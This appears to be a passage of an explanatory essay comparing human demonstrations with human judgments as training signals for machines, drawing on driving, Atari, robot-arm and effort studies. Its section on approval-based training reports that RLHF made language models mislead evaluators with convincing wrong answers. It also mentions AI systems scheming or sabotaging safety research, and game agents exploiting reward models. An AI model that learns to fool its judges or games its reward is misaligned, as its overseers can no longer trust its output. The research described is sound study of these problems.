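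A proof that P ≠ NP would show only that some problems whose solutions are easy to check are hard to solve. It would not establish that judging is easier than doing in general, because NP excludes problems whose solutions are hard to check.

Confirming that a program is secure can be much harder than showing that it is not. Suppose a fast program takes an input of 100 bits, and someone claims that one input makes it leak a password. They can prove this by supplying the input, which takes a moment to try. If they claim instead that no input leaks the password, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs to rule out. That is far too many to test, and there may be no short argument that covers them all.

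Everyday experience is similarly selective. People tend to delegate work they can check, such as building a smartphone, so most of the delegated work they see is easy to evaluate. Peer review looks quick partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error. A reviewer who had to guarantee that a paper contained no mistakes might need as much time as the researchers who wrote it.

### Output selected to please the judge

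When a machine trains on human approval, the judge stops seeing ordinary attempts and increasingly sees whatever people approved before. This can ruin the results even if the judge is very accurate on ordinary attempts.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a machine's attempts is correct, ten are wrong in ways the judge cannot see, and the rest are obviously wrong. The judge approves the first two kinds and rejects the rest, which is the right decision 99 percent of the time. But only one of every 11 approved attempts is correct, so a machine that learns to produce what the judge approves will mostly learn to produce convincing mistakes. This problem gets worse as tasks get harder, because correct attempts become rarer while convincing mistakes may stay just as common.

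This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. A critic raised this problem with Leike's plan to use AI systems for research on how to make AI safe. Leike had told the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, "including alignment research". In the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment*, which outlines the plan, the critic objected that selecting research that looks promising to reviewers also rewards research that fools them. The critic concluded that evaluation is not easier "when Goodhart is the main problem to begin with".

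The reply was that the gap between judging and doing depends on the field. Mathematicians can recognize a proof far more easily than they can find one, and the same is often true in physics and computer science. The gap is smaller in fields that rest on complicated judgments. Critics point to cryptography, where people had to discover ways to attack ciphers before they could judge whether a cipher was any good. Tests of the widely used AES cipher show that it resists the attacks people know about. Defenders answer that recognizing an attack is still easier than inventing one, which is true but helps only after someone has invented the attack.

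Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method Christiano and colleagues used for the backflip.) They gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or solved a programming problem. Training on human approval made the models more convincing but no more accurate, though nobody had trained them to deceive. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The models were small and the evaluators had little time, so these figures are not a good guide to today's models. More time would presumably help the evaluators, while a stronger model could make its mistakes harder to spot.

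Some of the work that people now want to give to AI systems may be hard to check even with plenty of time. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that safety research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They describe the purpose of the research as estimating the probability that the next AI system is not *scheming*, or secretly working against its developers. They expect the results to contain systematic errors that nobody detects, even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to sabotage it. This is an argument and not an experiment, but hiring more judges would not fix the problem it describes. Five reviewers who each independently miss a flaw half the time will all miss it only 3 percent of the time, but if they share a blind spot, they will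 all miss it every time.

### When the judge has the advantage

Conditions for judging are nearly ideal when a person watches a robot arm carry coffee across a table. Any spill is visible, the run lasts a few seconds, the clumsy robot has not learned which mistakes the judge overlooks, and everyone knows what a full cup looks like.

If the robot has to close a flask for a long journey instead, a leak may not appear for hours, so the judge has to predict the outcome from the motion, like the novices who watched free throws. Cleaning a whole kitchen takes too long to watch attentively, and most people cannot remember one run well enough to compare it with another. Short clips of the video are easier to watch but may leave out the moment that shows whether the work was good. Short runs that include their own results are the easiest to judge.

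Long training on a judge's approval can also make judging harder, even in the coffee task. A robot that has gone through thousands of rounds might learn to spill on the side of the cup the camera doesn't show. Moving the camera or weighing the cup after a random sample of runs would expose this, as long as the training doesn't reward the robot for passing those checks too.

A judge who lacks the relevant knowledge can misjudge even a short run that they can see clearly. A layperson may think two surgical knots look equally good on video even if one of them will slip. In that case, a surgeon's demonstration is a better guide than the layperson's preference, even if the surgeon has tied better knots.

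## How far apart are demonstrations and judgments in experiments?

The most direct way to measure the gap between people's demonstrations and their judgments would be to have them perform a task and then rate several runs, including their own, without knowing which is theirs. Driving experiments have come closest to this. Most experiments with games and robots compare machines trained on demonstrations with machines trained on judgments. That evidence is less direct, because a machine can copy a good demonstration badly.

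### Riding with a copy of yourself

In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu, Yang and colleagues had 15 students drive a 9.6-mile route in a simulator, with lane changes, merges and turns. In a second session, the students were passengers while the car drove parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's, and their own. To keep students from recognizing their own driving, the researchers changed the scenery, reordered the tasks and smoothed the steering. They scored how defensive each style was from measures such as following distance and turning speed.

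On average, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, and the difference was statistically significant. But only nine of the 15 preferred a different style on at least one of the four tasks, so the other six seem to have been happy with their own driving throughout. When each task was tested separately, the difference was significant on only two. On another task, in which a slow car forced a lane change, several students had driven more cautiously than any of the other cars they rode in, and on average the students preferred a less defensive style than their own. The overall test counted each student once per task, which probably makes the result look more certain than a sample of 15 people allows.

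On each task, 80 to 93 percent of the students preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was their own had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their actual style. Many of these students would presumably tell a carmaker that they wanted a car that drives like them, but a car trained on recordings of their driving would not be what they wanted.

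*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024) used a more realistic simulator, which moves with the simulated car. Of 42 participants, ten dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 steered along a rural road with more than 30 curves while the simulator controlled the speed, and the researchers secretly recorded their steering. The participants then rode along the same road in four driving styles and rated each ride.

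| Steering style | Average satisfaction (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| "Passive": gentle cornering, moves away from oncoming trucks | 8.3 |
| Stays in the center of the lane | 7.9 |
| Replay of the participant's own steering | 7.0 |
| "Sportive": cuts corners, higher forces | 5.7 |

Only 18 percent of the participants clearly recognized the replay of their own steering, and 23 percent saw no resemblance at all.

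In *Should Self-Driving Cars Mimic Human Driving Behaviors?*, Craig and Nojoumian surveyed 352 people online about how they drive and how they would want a self-driving car to drive. They converted the answers into an aggressiveness score from 0 to 1. The average was 0.48 for how people drove and 0.38 for how they wanted the car to drive. The difference was larger for women (0.47 against 0.34) than for men (0.50 against 0.44).

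These respondents wanted a car that drove more mildly than they said they did, whereas Basu and colleagues' students wanted the style they believed was their own. Distrust may explain the discrepancy, since the survey respondents had to imagine the car instead of riding in it. The difference between their own driving and the car they wanted was statistically significant among people who distrusted self-driving cars but not among people who trusted them. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021), a summary of the survey, concludes that people who trust the technology want a car that matches their own driving. That conclusion is too strong, because a real difference can fail to reach significance in a small group.

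### A lack of skill, or a passenger's preference?

People may drive exactly as they want to and still want to be driven differently. Basu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control, and Haselberger and colleagues cite evidence that the same motion feels more demanding to someone who is not driving. In that case the driver has made no mistake, and the demonstration is worse only as a guide to what a passenger wants.

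The survey result must come from preferences or expectations, because nobody drove. Basu and colleagues' result probably does too, because they smoothed out some of the unsteady steering and most of their measures, such as following distance, reflect choices more than skill.

Haselberger and colleagues' result is harder to interpret because their replays included any mistakes people made in a simulator that was unfamiliar to most of them. Satisfaction also varied more from ride to ride with the replays than with the passive style, as one would expect if some people steered much better than others. So the low ratings could be due to clumsy steering, passengers' preference for caution, or both.

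None of these researchers asked people to demonstrate how an automated car should drive. Basu and colleagues, for example, told their students to drive as they would on real roads. People might come much closer to what they want as passengers if asked to demonstrate it, but these experiments don't test that.

The wider literature is also divided. Haselberger and colleagues list four studies in which people preferred their own driving style, two that suggest the opposite, and two in which the answer depended on age. Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, call the evidence inconclusive. They point out that researchers who model individual drivers usually check how closely a model copies the recorded driving, not whether the driver likes the result.

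### Nine Atari games

Video games keep score, so researchers can measure a demonstrator and a machine on the same scale. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained machines on nine games without showing them the score. Their method had three parts:

1. The machine learned to copy between three and nine rounds of each game, played by an expert game tester.
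2. The machine then played by itself, and an annotator compared pairs of clips from its play, each 1.7 seconds long. The largest experiments used 6,800 comparisons per game.
3. A reward model learned to predict the comparisons. The machine trained to increase the predicted reward, while another part of its training objective kept favoring the tester's moves.

In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred whichever clip earned more points, so the results show what a machine can learn from nearly perfect comparisons, not from human ones.

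Ibarz and colleagues compared this method with imitation alone on nine games. They report seven wins in the abstract, but in the results section they write that the method won on every game except Private Eye, which makes eight. Both counts can be right if they refer to different conditions, since the researchers varied the number of comparisons and the use of the demonstrations. The method beat imitation on six games in every condition and on seven with about 1,000 comparisons, which is probably where the abstract's figure comes from. The eighth win presumably needed more comparisons or a particular setup.

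These wins do not show that the tester played badly, because imitation alone does poorly on most Atari games even with a good demonstrator. This is probably because small mistakes take the machine into situations the tester never faced, where it has nothing to copy. The tester's own scores are a better measure of the tester's skill. The table compares them with the scores of machines that learned from demonstrations and 6,800 simulated comparisons, and of machines that used the same algorithm with the true game score as their reward.

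| Game | Tester's average | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
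| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

The tester outscored the machine that learned from comparisons on six of the nine games. On five of those six, the tester also beat the machine that learned from the true score. Better judgments would probably not have closed the gap there, because the learning algorithm was too weak. The machine that learned from comparisons beat the tester on Breakout, Enduro and Pong, the three games where the tester was least impressive. Ibarz and colleagues call only the Enduro and Pong results superhuman, presumably because the tester's 38 points at Breakout is a poor score for a person.

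In Enduro, a racing game, the machine scored about 1,600 with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations, compared with 1,200 when it had demonstrations too. With demonstrations, the training objective kept pushing it to imitate a tester it had already surpassed. Gradually removing the pressure to imitate raised the Enduro score but lowered scores on Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, where the tester was much better than the machine.

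In Private Eye, the comparisons hurt performance. The simulated annotator always read the score correctly, but players rarely earn points, so most pairs of 1.7-second clips contained none and the annotator could only call them equal. The reward model learned little from these answers, and maximizing its predictions probably drew the machine away from the tester's good play. The researchers removed most of the harm by automatically adding comparisons that ranked a clip of the tester above a clip of the machine. The scores in the table include these extra comparisons.

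People also have to keep making comparisons during training. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on finished reward models from successful runs, without further feedback. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. They found ways to earn a high predicted reward while their real scores collapsed. During ordinary training, an annotator would see such behavior and rate it lower.

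### What real annotators achieved

Ibarz and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with human contractors who had no background in reinforcement learning. The machines did about as well on most games as they had with simulated comparisons, but they did better only on Beamrider and clearly worse on Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

The contractors gave the wrong answer in 5 to 10 percent of comparisons, which made a large difference only in Montezuma's Revenge. Their own ideas about good play caused more trouble. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the machine could gain by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized dying, which the game does not, and the machine became passive. They also favored clips in which the machine seemed to be exploring, and this trapped it in repetitive,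 useless movements.

Whether all of these count as bad judgments depends on the goal. Someone who would rather watch a character survive than score isn't making a mistake. But the contractors presumably didn't want a character that refuses to move, so their judgments of short clips favored behavior they would not have approved of over a whole game.

Christiano and colleagues had also compared human and simulated judgments. On their simulated robots, human comparisons ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient. On their Atari games, human comparisons often worked about as well as a set of simulated ones 40 percent smaller. Human judgment had an advantage in Enduro, where the contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking another car. The game gives no such partial credit, and a machine playing at random rarely overtakes another car.

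Their backflip is the clearest case of judgment succeeding where demonstration is impossible, but the conditions were favorable because the researchers gave the 900 comparisons themselves and understood the learning system. They also taught a simulated running robot to move forward on one leg, with 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro to keep level with traffic, with about 1,300. No score existed for these behaviors, so the evidence of success is that people could see in the videos that the machine was doing what they had asked.

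### Steering robot arms

Even experienced operators can give poor demonstrations on robot arms. The Stanford AI Lab describes a user with extensive practice in controlling robots who used a simple controller to try to move an arm smoothly around an obstacle to a target. The motion was choppy and the arm never quite reached the target. The arm has more joints than the controller has axes. More complex controllers can remove that limit, but people find them unintuitive and still struggle.

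DemPref is a method that starts with demonstrations and then asks people for comparisons. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) reported an experiment in which 15 people preferred a robot trained with both kinds of data to one trained with demonstrations alone. Participants also said they would rather use DemPref again, but they did not rate it as significantly easier to use (p = 0.297), despite their trouble with the controls.

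Several participants blamed the waiting. The computer took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for 15 questions, and one person said that giving demonstrations had taken less time overall. Another found it hard to tell what the two runs in a question were meant to contrast, a problem that would remain even if faster computers shortened the wait.

Palan and colleagues did not score the demonstrations themselves, so their experiment shows that judgments helped the robot but not how far the demonstrations fell short. *RL-100* (2025) measures the gap more directly by comparing human operators with machines trained by reinforcement learning on the same robot in eight physical tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects. The machines succeeded more often and finished faster. Their lead was especially large on tasks that needed quick corrections or a stable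 grip on objects in varying positions.

This means the robots could do better than the operators made them do. If people would choose the faster and more reliable runs, as seems likely, the operators' demonstrations were worse than their judgments. The comparison doesn't show why, but the operators may have lacked control, reacted too slowly, or saved effort by accepting an adequate run.

Two papers from 2026 compare machines with other machines, so they provide less evidence about the human operators. In *ReDOA*, one robot learned a task by copying human demonstrations, and another learned it from a teacher program that had practiced in simulation. The second robot worked more efficiently. *ReDOA* attributes this to the teacher having already found efficient strategies based on the positions of the robot and the object.

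In *ROVE* (2026), a humanoid robot was trained to erase a whiteboard and put bread into a toaster. Over repeated rounds of reinforcement learning, with people stepping in to help, its success rate rose from 45 to 80 percent on the whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent on the toaster. A robot that simply copied people's interventions hesitated often and did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations. Human behavior was useful in both cases, but the robot improved more when it could also learn which behavior worked.

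### What demonstrations still supply

Ibarz and colleagues estimate that comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. They assume 750 comparisons per hour, and a choice between two clips gives at most one bit, so the limit is about 750 bits. The real figure is lower because many answers are predictable.

An hour of demonstration can contain far more information than an hour of comparisons. In the Atari experiments, a player chooses one of 18 actions about 15 times a second, which is up to 4.2 bits per choice and about 225,000 bits per hour. Most of this is redundant, since a player running right will usually keep running right. But if even 1 percent were useful, that would be 2,250 bits, or three times the limit for comparisons.

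Demonstrations can also lead a machine to situations it would not find on its own. With comparisons alone, the machines made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, because when a machine never gets near a reward, no clip of its play is much better than another. About 20 minutes of the tester's play got the machine past this point in Montezuma's Revenge. Collecting 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours and would not have done the same.

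Even a fifth of the tester's play, typically a single round of the game, improved results significantly. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. These figures include only the time spent playing, not the practice that made the tester good.

Palan and colleagues found similar savings in simulations of simpler tasks, where one demonstration replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons. With one demonstration and ten comparisons, their learner estimated the reward as accurately as it did with 30 comparisons alone on a driving task, 35 on a spacecraft landing and 20 on reaching with a robot arm.

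Collecting the demonstrations first also helps. Bıyık and colleagues proved that asking questions after the demonstrations yields at least as much information as asking them before. A demonstration reveals the same amount whenever the person gives it, because the person is not responding to the learner's questions. But the learner can ask better questions once it has a rough idea of what the person wants, because it can ask about what is still unclear.

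The proof assumes that demonstrations follow the Boltzmann-rational model, so it doesn't cover people who make the same mistake every time. With such people, the learner may assign high probability to the wrong reward and ask about the wrong details. Palan and colleagues saw signs of this on the reaching task, where good demonstrations were hardest to produce. Three demonstrations led to worse results than one, though still better than none.

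One remedy is to let people judge their own demonstrations. In a variant of DemPref, the learner asks the person to rank the original demonstration against two new runs. If the person ranks a new run first, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. In simulated driving that began with a poor demonstration, it took far more than 25 ordinary questions to match the results of ten of these. The benefit was smaller when the first demonstration was good, since there was less to improve.

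## Why do demonstrators cut corners?

To keep a coffee cup level while guiding a robot arm, a person has to hold the arm steady, watch the cup and move slowly, perhaps a hundred times in a row. Someone who could do this well every time may decide it isn't worth the effort.

### What a movement costs

*What makes a reach movement effortful?* (Morel, Ulbrich and Gail, 2017) measured how hard arm movements feel. Participants moved a handle toward a target against resistance that the researchers controlled. In each trial they tried two movements, then had to say which felt easier and repeat it, so an honest answer saved them work. The computer kept adjusting the resistance of one movement until the two felt equally hard.

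In one experiment, people chose between making a movement twice and making it once against more resistance. If effort rose in proportion to force, two movements against 9 newtons would feel as hard as one against 18. (A newton is about the weight of a small apple.) If effort rose with the square of force, they would feel as hard as one against about 13 newtons, since 13² is roughly twice 9². For two participants, the options felt equally hard when the single movement was against 12 and 14 newtons, respectively. Across the whole group, the best estimate of the exponent relating effort to force was 2, with a 95 percent interval from 1.56 to 2.48. The method assumes that making the same movement twice takes exactly twice the effort.

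If effort is the square of force, going from 4 to 5 newtons adds 9 units of effort, and going from 9 to 10 adds 19. The last bit of care takes the most effort and also improves quality the least, because a motion slightly sloppier than the best possible one is almost as good. So as long as better runs take more effort, a person who minds the effort at all will stop a little short of their best. Caring more about quality makes the shortfall smaller but doesn't remove it.

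Movements that took longer also felt harder. One that lasted 1.3 to 2 seconds against 5 newtons felt as hard as one that took less than 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons. Distance made no measurable difference when the duration stayed the same. Careful demonstrations usually take longer, so people have a reason to hurry. Participants also found it harder to move the hand away from the middle of the body than toward it, so a right-handed demonstrator may favor leftward paths for reasons unrelated to the task.

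The square is probably a good approximation for moderate reaching movements, but not a general law. Morel and colleagues list studies of people squeezing or pushing without moving, which produced several different curves, including one with an exponent of 1.1. Felt effort also isn't just the energy used. According to *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making*, energy use alone cannot explain why people move faster when the reward is larger.

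### Mental effort and "good enough"

People also avoid thinking hard. The review *Cognitive control as a multivariate optimization problem* (Ritz, Leng and Shenhav, 2021) cites experiments in which people gave up money, and even accepted pain, to avoid mentally demanding tasks. Paying for performance often makes people faster, more accurate and more consistent. In one experiment the review describes, people became slower and less accurate over a long session of a task with distracting cues. Offering money near the end counteracted the decline, which suggests that the tired participants could still do better but had not found it worthwhile. Some responded by concentrating on speed and others on accuracy.

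How people are rewarded affects which corners they cut. Ritz and colleagues ran an experiment with the Stroop task, in which people name the color of a printed word and ignore what the word says. Participants worked at their own pace, so being careful enough to get every answer right would have meant finishing fewer trials and earning less. They needed less certainty before answering when correct answers earned more, and became more careful when errors cost more.

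A demonstrator who earns a fixed sum for each accepted run can earn more by working roughly. If rough runs take 40 seconds each and the employer accepts 90 percent of them, while careful runs take 60 seconds and always pass, the rough worker delivers 81 accepted runs an hour and the careful one 60.

Instead of calculating like this, people may be *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for setting a standard and accepting the first result that meets it. The quality of their work then depends on the standard. If the standard is that the robot finished the task, a run full of detours meets it as well as a clean one.

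A machine that learns from such runs copies much of the waste. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained robots on demonstrations that contained detours. The robots kept about 90 percent of the extra path length but only 45 percent of the extra jerkiness. When 80 percent of the training data contained detours, the robots worked 29 percent more slowly. The team recommends accepting demonstrations based on the directness, smoothness and duration of the motion, not just success.

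### The most tiring method gives the cleanest data

*How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) compared three ways to demonstrate a task on a robot arm with seven joints: guiding the arm by hand, moving a virtual reality (VR) controller, and using a spacemouse, a kind of joystick for 3D movement. One person practiced all three equally, then gave 100 demonstrations with each method for each of three tasks. The researchers trained a separate policy on each set of 100 demonstrations and tested it 20 times.

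Hand guidance produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning a glass upside down. Its data were also the most consistent in these two tasks, meaning that the demonstrator acted similarly in similar situations. Hand guidance did worse when the robot had to press down hard on a sanitizer bottle. The system recorded how the arm moved but not how hard the demonstrator pushed, so the robot's replay of the motion failed at first. The correction that made the replay work also made it jerky.

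Li and colleagues then had 12 students try all three methods. The students needed less practice with hand guidance and found it less frustrating and less mentally demanding, but more physically demanding. Overall they rated it the least demanding of the three. Yet most said they would use one of the remote controls to collect a large dataset.

People may tolerate a physical load for five demonstrations but not for 500, which would explain why the same people gave both answers. But the students were also avoiding a delay, because the robot has to replay each hand-guided motion before the data are usable. They were also only predicting what they would do. The study shows that people would give up cleaner data to save effort and time, but it doesn't show that their hand-guided demonstrations get worse when they have to give many.

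Li and colleagues' solution was to combine a few hand-guided demonstrations with a larger number from the VR controller. On the drawer and glass tasks, policies trained on the mixture succeeded about 20 percent more often on average than policies trained on either kind alone. The robot turned the glass over in 75 percent of attempts after 100 mixed demonstrations and in 70 percent after 100 hand-guided ones, which took the demonstrator more physical work.

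Comparing runs avoids most of this physical load, and Merker and colleagues (October 2026) found no sign that it was more mentally tiring than hand guidance. Excluding physical demand, workload averaged 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for hand guidance, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the hand-guidance ratings came from an earlier study. The figures for the questions also include only the conditions in which the robot told people which aspect of the runs to look at. These hints significantly reduced the workload, so questions without them are probably more tiring than the comparison suggests.

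Long sessions are hard on demonstrators even when they don't have to push anything. Maniformer timed how long operators worked before they reported discomfort, in nine sessions with each type of display. They lasted an average of about 62 minutes with an ordinary screen, 63 with a 3D screen and 19 with a VR headset. These averages exclude four short sessions as outliers, two with the 3D screen and two with the headset. Including them lowers the average to about 54 minutes for the 3D screen and 16 for the headset. Maniformer measured discomfort, not the quality of the demonstrations, so the figures show when people might start to cut corners but not whether they do.

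### Unwilling or unable?

A poor demonstration may look the same whether the person didn't try or didn't know how, but the two explanations predict different results when conditions change.

| Change | Someone who is cutting corners | Someone who lacks the skill |
|---|---|---|
| More pay for better runs | Improves at once | Improves little, unless the money leads them to practice |
| More time for each run | Uses it only if the time is paid or the work is pleasant | Improves if moving slowly or trying again helps, even without extra pay |
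| More practice at the same pay | Finds each run easier, and may work faster instead of better | Improves gradually |
| Bonus pay ends | Returns to the old quality | Keeps whatever they learned |

Changing demonstrators' pay is the clearest test of whether they lack skill or willingness, especially once they have stopped improving with practice. Practice alone is a poor test because it makes a good run both easier to achieve and less tiring. None of these studies of robot teaching varied the pay, so they provide better evidence about skill than about willingness.

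Sakr, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Demonstration Quality for Robot Learning and Generalization*, had 27 people guide a robot's arm by hand to press buttons on a box. The participants received no instructions and gave 54 demonstrations on each of two days. A program learned from the demonstrations, and the researchers calculated how often its motions would reach the button without a collision. They called the 12 people whose first-day demonstrations led to a success rate above 80 percent "fast adapters" and the other 15 "slow adapters". From the first day to the second, the success rate rose from 60 to 86 percent for the slow adapters and from 81 to 90 percent for the fast ones.

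On the harder side of the box, where the arm had to reach around into a tight space, the slow adapters' success rate stayed near 49 percent throughout the first day and reached 87 percent by the end of the second. Such gradual improvement fits a lack of skill better than a lack of effort. Some of this gain may be a statistical artifact, though, because the researchers sorted people by their first-day scores, and anyone who was unlucky that day would tend to do better on the next. Sakr and colleagues also found that reported experience was a weak guide to how quickly people adapted, since only half of the fast adapters said they had worked with robots before.

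The Maniformer team followed six operators for five to seven weeks, during which their output rose from 180–400 successful items per hour to 790–1,030. Novices tended to move one part of the robot at a time, while experienced operators overlapped the movements. These figures measure only speed, so some of the gain could come from operators learning how rough a run can be and still count as a success.

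Equipment can make a willing and skilled person look careless. In a Maniformer simulation, adding a 200-millisecond delay between the operator's command and the robot's motion doubled the average time to reach a 2-centimeter target, from 13 to 26 seconds, because operators overshot, waited and corrected themselves. With better controls, which let operators steer the robot's base and head with a headset while software moved its waist, the median time to pick something up from the floor and put it on a table fell from 35.7 to 16.7 seconds.

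One way to find weak demonstrators is to measure how much their runs vary. Sakr, Van der Loos and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Matters*, calculated the length, smoothness and other properties of hand-guided motions in studies of 24 and 30 people. The consistency of these properties predicted 70 percent of the robot's task success rates in the first study and 89 percent in the second. They preferred consistency to raw measures such as path length because a long path may reflect a difficult task rather than a bad demonstrator. But consistency reveals a lack of skill better than a lack of effort, because a person who takes the same shortcut every time is still consistent.

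Coaching might help with both problems. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar et al., 2026) describes a system that reviews each attempt at steering a humanoid robot. One AI model tracks the task's progress in the video, while ordinary software checks for jerky motion, stalling, an unsteady gripper and joints near their limits. A second AI model then generates feedback for the operator on what went wrong, when it happened and what to change. In a test on 100 recorded attempts, the system caught 24 of 28 failures and wrongly flagged two successes. It took 43 seconds per attempt, or about 20 if it started during the attempt, whereas an expert took 15.

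Three novices tried the system. On a task of passing an object from one robot hand to the other, the operator who received feedback succeeded in 87 percent of 30 attempts. The two who received none succeeded in 67 and 53 percent. Only one person was coached, so the gap could easily be due to differences between individuals. An attempt counted as a success if it had three errors or fewer, and the system that gave the advice also helped to define the errors, so the coached operator may partly have learned to meet the system's criteria. Even in a larger trial, it would be hard to separate skill from effort, because people may try harder when they know that every attempt will be graded.

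### When people do more than the task requires

When demonstrators know that someone will learn from them, they often do extra work to make their meaning clear. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a cook teaching a beginner to prepare chicken, who makes sure the beginner sees them wash their hands after touching the raw meat.

In their first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the right goal. The other half earned a bonus based on how well a partner, who did not know the goal, did after seeing their moves. Although reaching a goal already reveals which one it is, those teaching a partner more often chose a route that ruled out the other goals early, in an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task.

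The second experiment used a grid with orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each color was either safe or dangerous, and the researchers told participants which. Stepping on a dangerous tile lost them two points. Some of the 58 participants only had to reach the goal. Others also heard that another person would watch their path and then cross a different grid, and that this learner's points would count toward their own bonus. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were teaching went out of their way to cross several safe colors and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, they returned to squares they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Both groups earned about the same number of points for their own paths, because safe tiles didn't reduce their score. The detours took only time and a few extra key presses, so the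 experiment doesn't show how much physical work people would do to teach.

A learner that treats every detour as a preference will misread these paths. If someone circles on orange tiles to show that orange is harmless, the learner may infer that they like orange. A learner that accounts for effort could make a bigger mistake, because the person seems to have worked hard to stay on orange. A robot that copied the path would probably go in circles too.

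Ho and colleagues nevertheless found that a standard inverse reinforcement learning method inferred the value of the tiles better from the teaching paths than from the efficient ones. They had restricted the method so that only the goal could have a positive value. The detours therefore counted only as evidence that orange tiles were safe, not that someone liked them.

Some detours are useful because they give the robot information it needs. Maniformer trained a robot to pick up a block that started outside its camera's view, using whichever hand was nearer. When the demonstrators already knew where the block was and reached straight for it, the robot chose the correct hand only about half the time, no better than guessing. When they first made the robot lean over and look, it chose correctly in all 30 trials. A filter that kept only the shortest demonstrations would have removed the ones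 in which the robot looked first.

A learner that assumes people are teaching can be misled when they are not. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a person walking on a pavement next to some grass. The robot knows that the pavement is allowed and has to work out whether the grass is too. If both were allowed, someone who was just walking would be equally likely to use either, while a teacher would deliberately walk on the grass. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person on the pavement. If it assumes ordinary walking, it concludes that there is a one in three chance that the grass is allowed, which is too weak a conclusion if the person is teaching. If it assumes teaching, it concludes that the grass is forbidden, which is far too strong if the person is just walking.

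Milli and Dragan proved that a learner that mistakes teaching for ordinary behavior does at least as well, on average, as one that mistakes ordinary behavior for teaching. Their proof starts with an ordinary demonstrator and a learner that interprets them correctly. If the person begins to teach, the result can't get worse, because teaching means choosing demonstrations that help that learner at least as much as before. If the learner instead begins to assume the person is teaching, the result can't get better, because it was already interpreting that person in the best way.

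They then tested both kinds of learner on the data from the colored tiles. The learner that assumed ordinary behavior did slightly better even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to people differing in how much they teach, which hurts the learner that assumes they are teaching. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not solve the problem. They suggest that simple robots that people find easy to teach may work better than robots designed to infer when they are being taught.

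## How can a learner separate what people want from the effort it costs to show it?

Someone who guides a robot arm along a short, rough path may prefer that path, or may be tired of holding up the arm. A learner that sees only the motion has to work out how much each reason contributed. People face the same problem when they watch each other, and psychologists have a theory about how they solve it.

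### Reward minus cost

Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, propose that people expect others to choose the action with the highest utility, meaning the reward they get minus the cost of getting it:

U = R − C

Suppose a woman can take either an orange or an apple. If both are within reach and she takes the orange, she probably likes oranges better, but perhaps only slightly. If the orange is on a high shelf and she climbs up for it, she must like oranges a good deal better. If she takes the apple instead, she may still prefer oranges, just not enough to climb.

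The more effort an action takes, the stronger the evidence that the person values the result. Someone who declines to act presumably doesn't want the result if acting would have been effortless, but may want it quite a lot if acting would have been exhausting. So when good demonstrations are tiring to give, a learner should be slow to conclude from poor ones that people don't care about quality.

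Five-year-olds can already separate preference from effort. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which a puppet chose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, but cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. The children inferred that the puppet preferred crackers, even though it had chosen each snack equally often. In another experiment, one puppet liked crackers more than cookies and a second liked them equally. Both took cookies from a low box and left the crackers on a high one. When asked which puppet couldn't climb, the children picked the one that preferred crackers, although neither puppet had tried.

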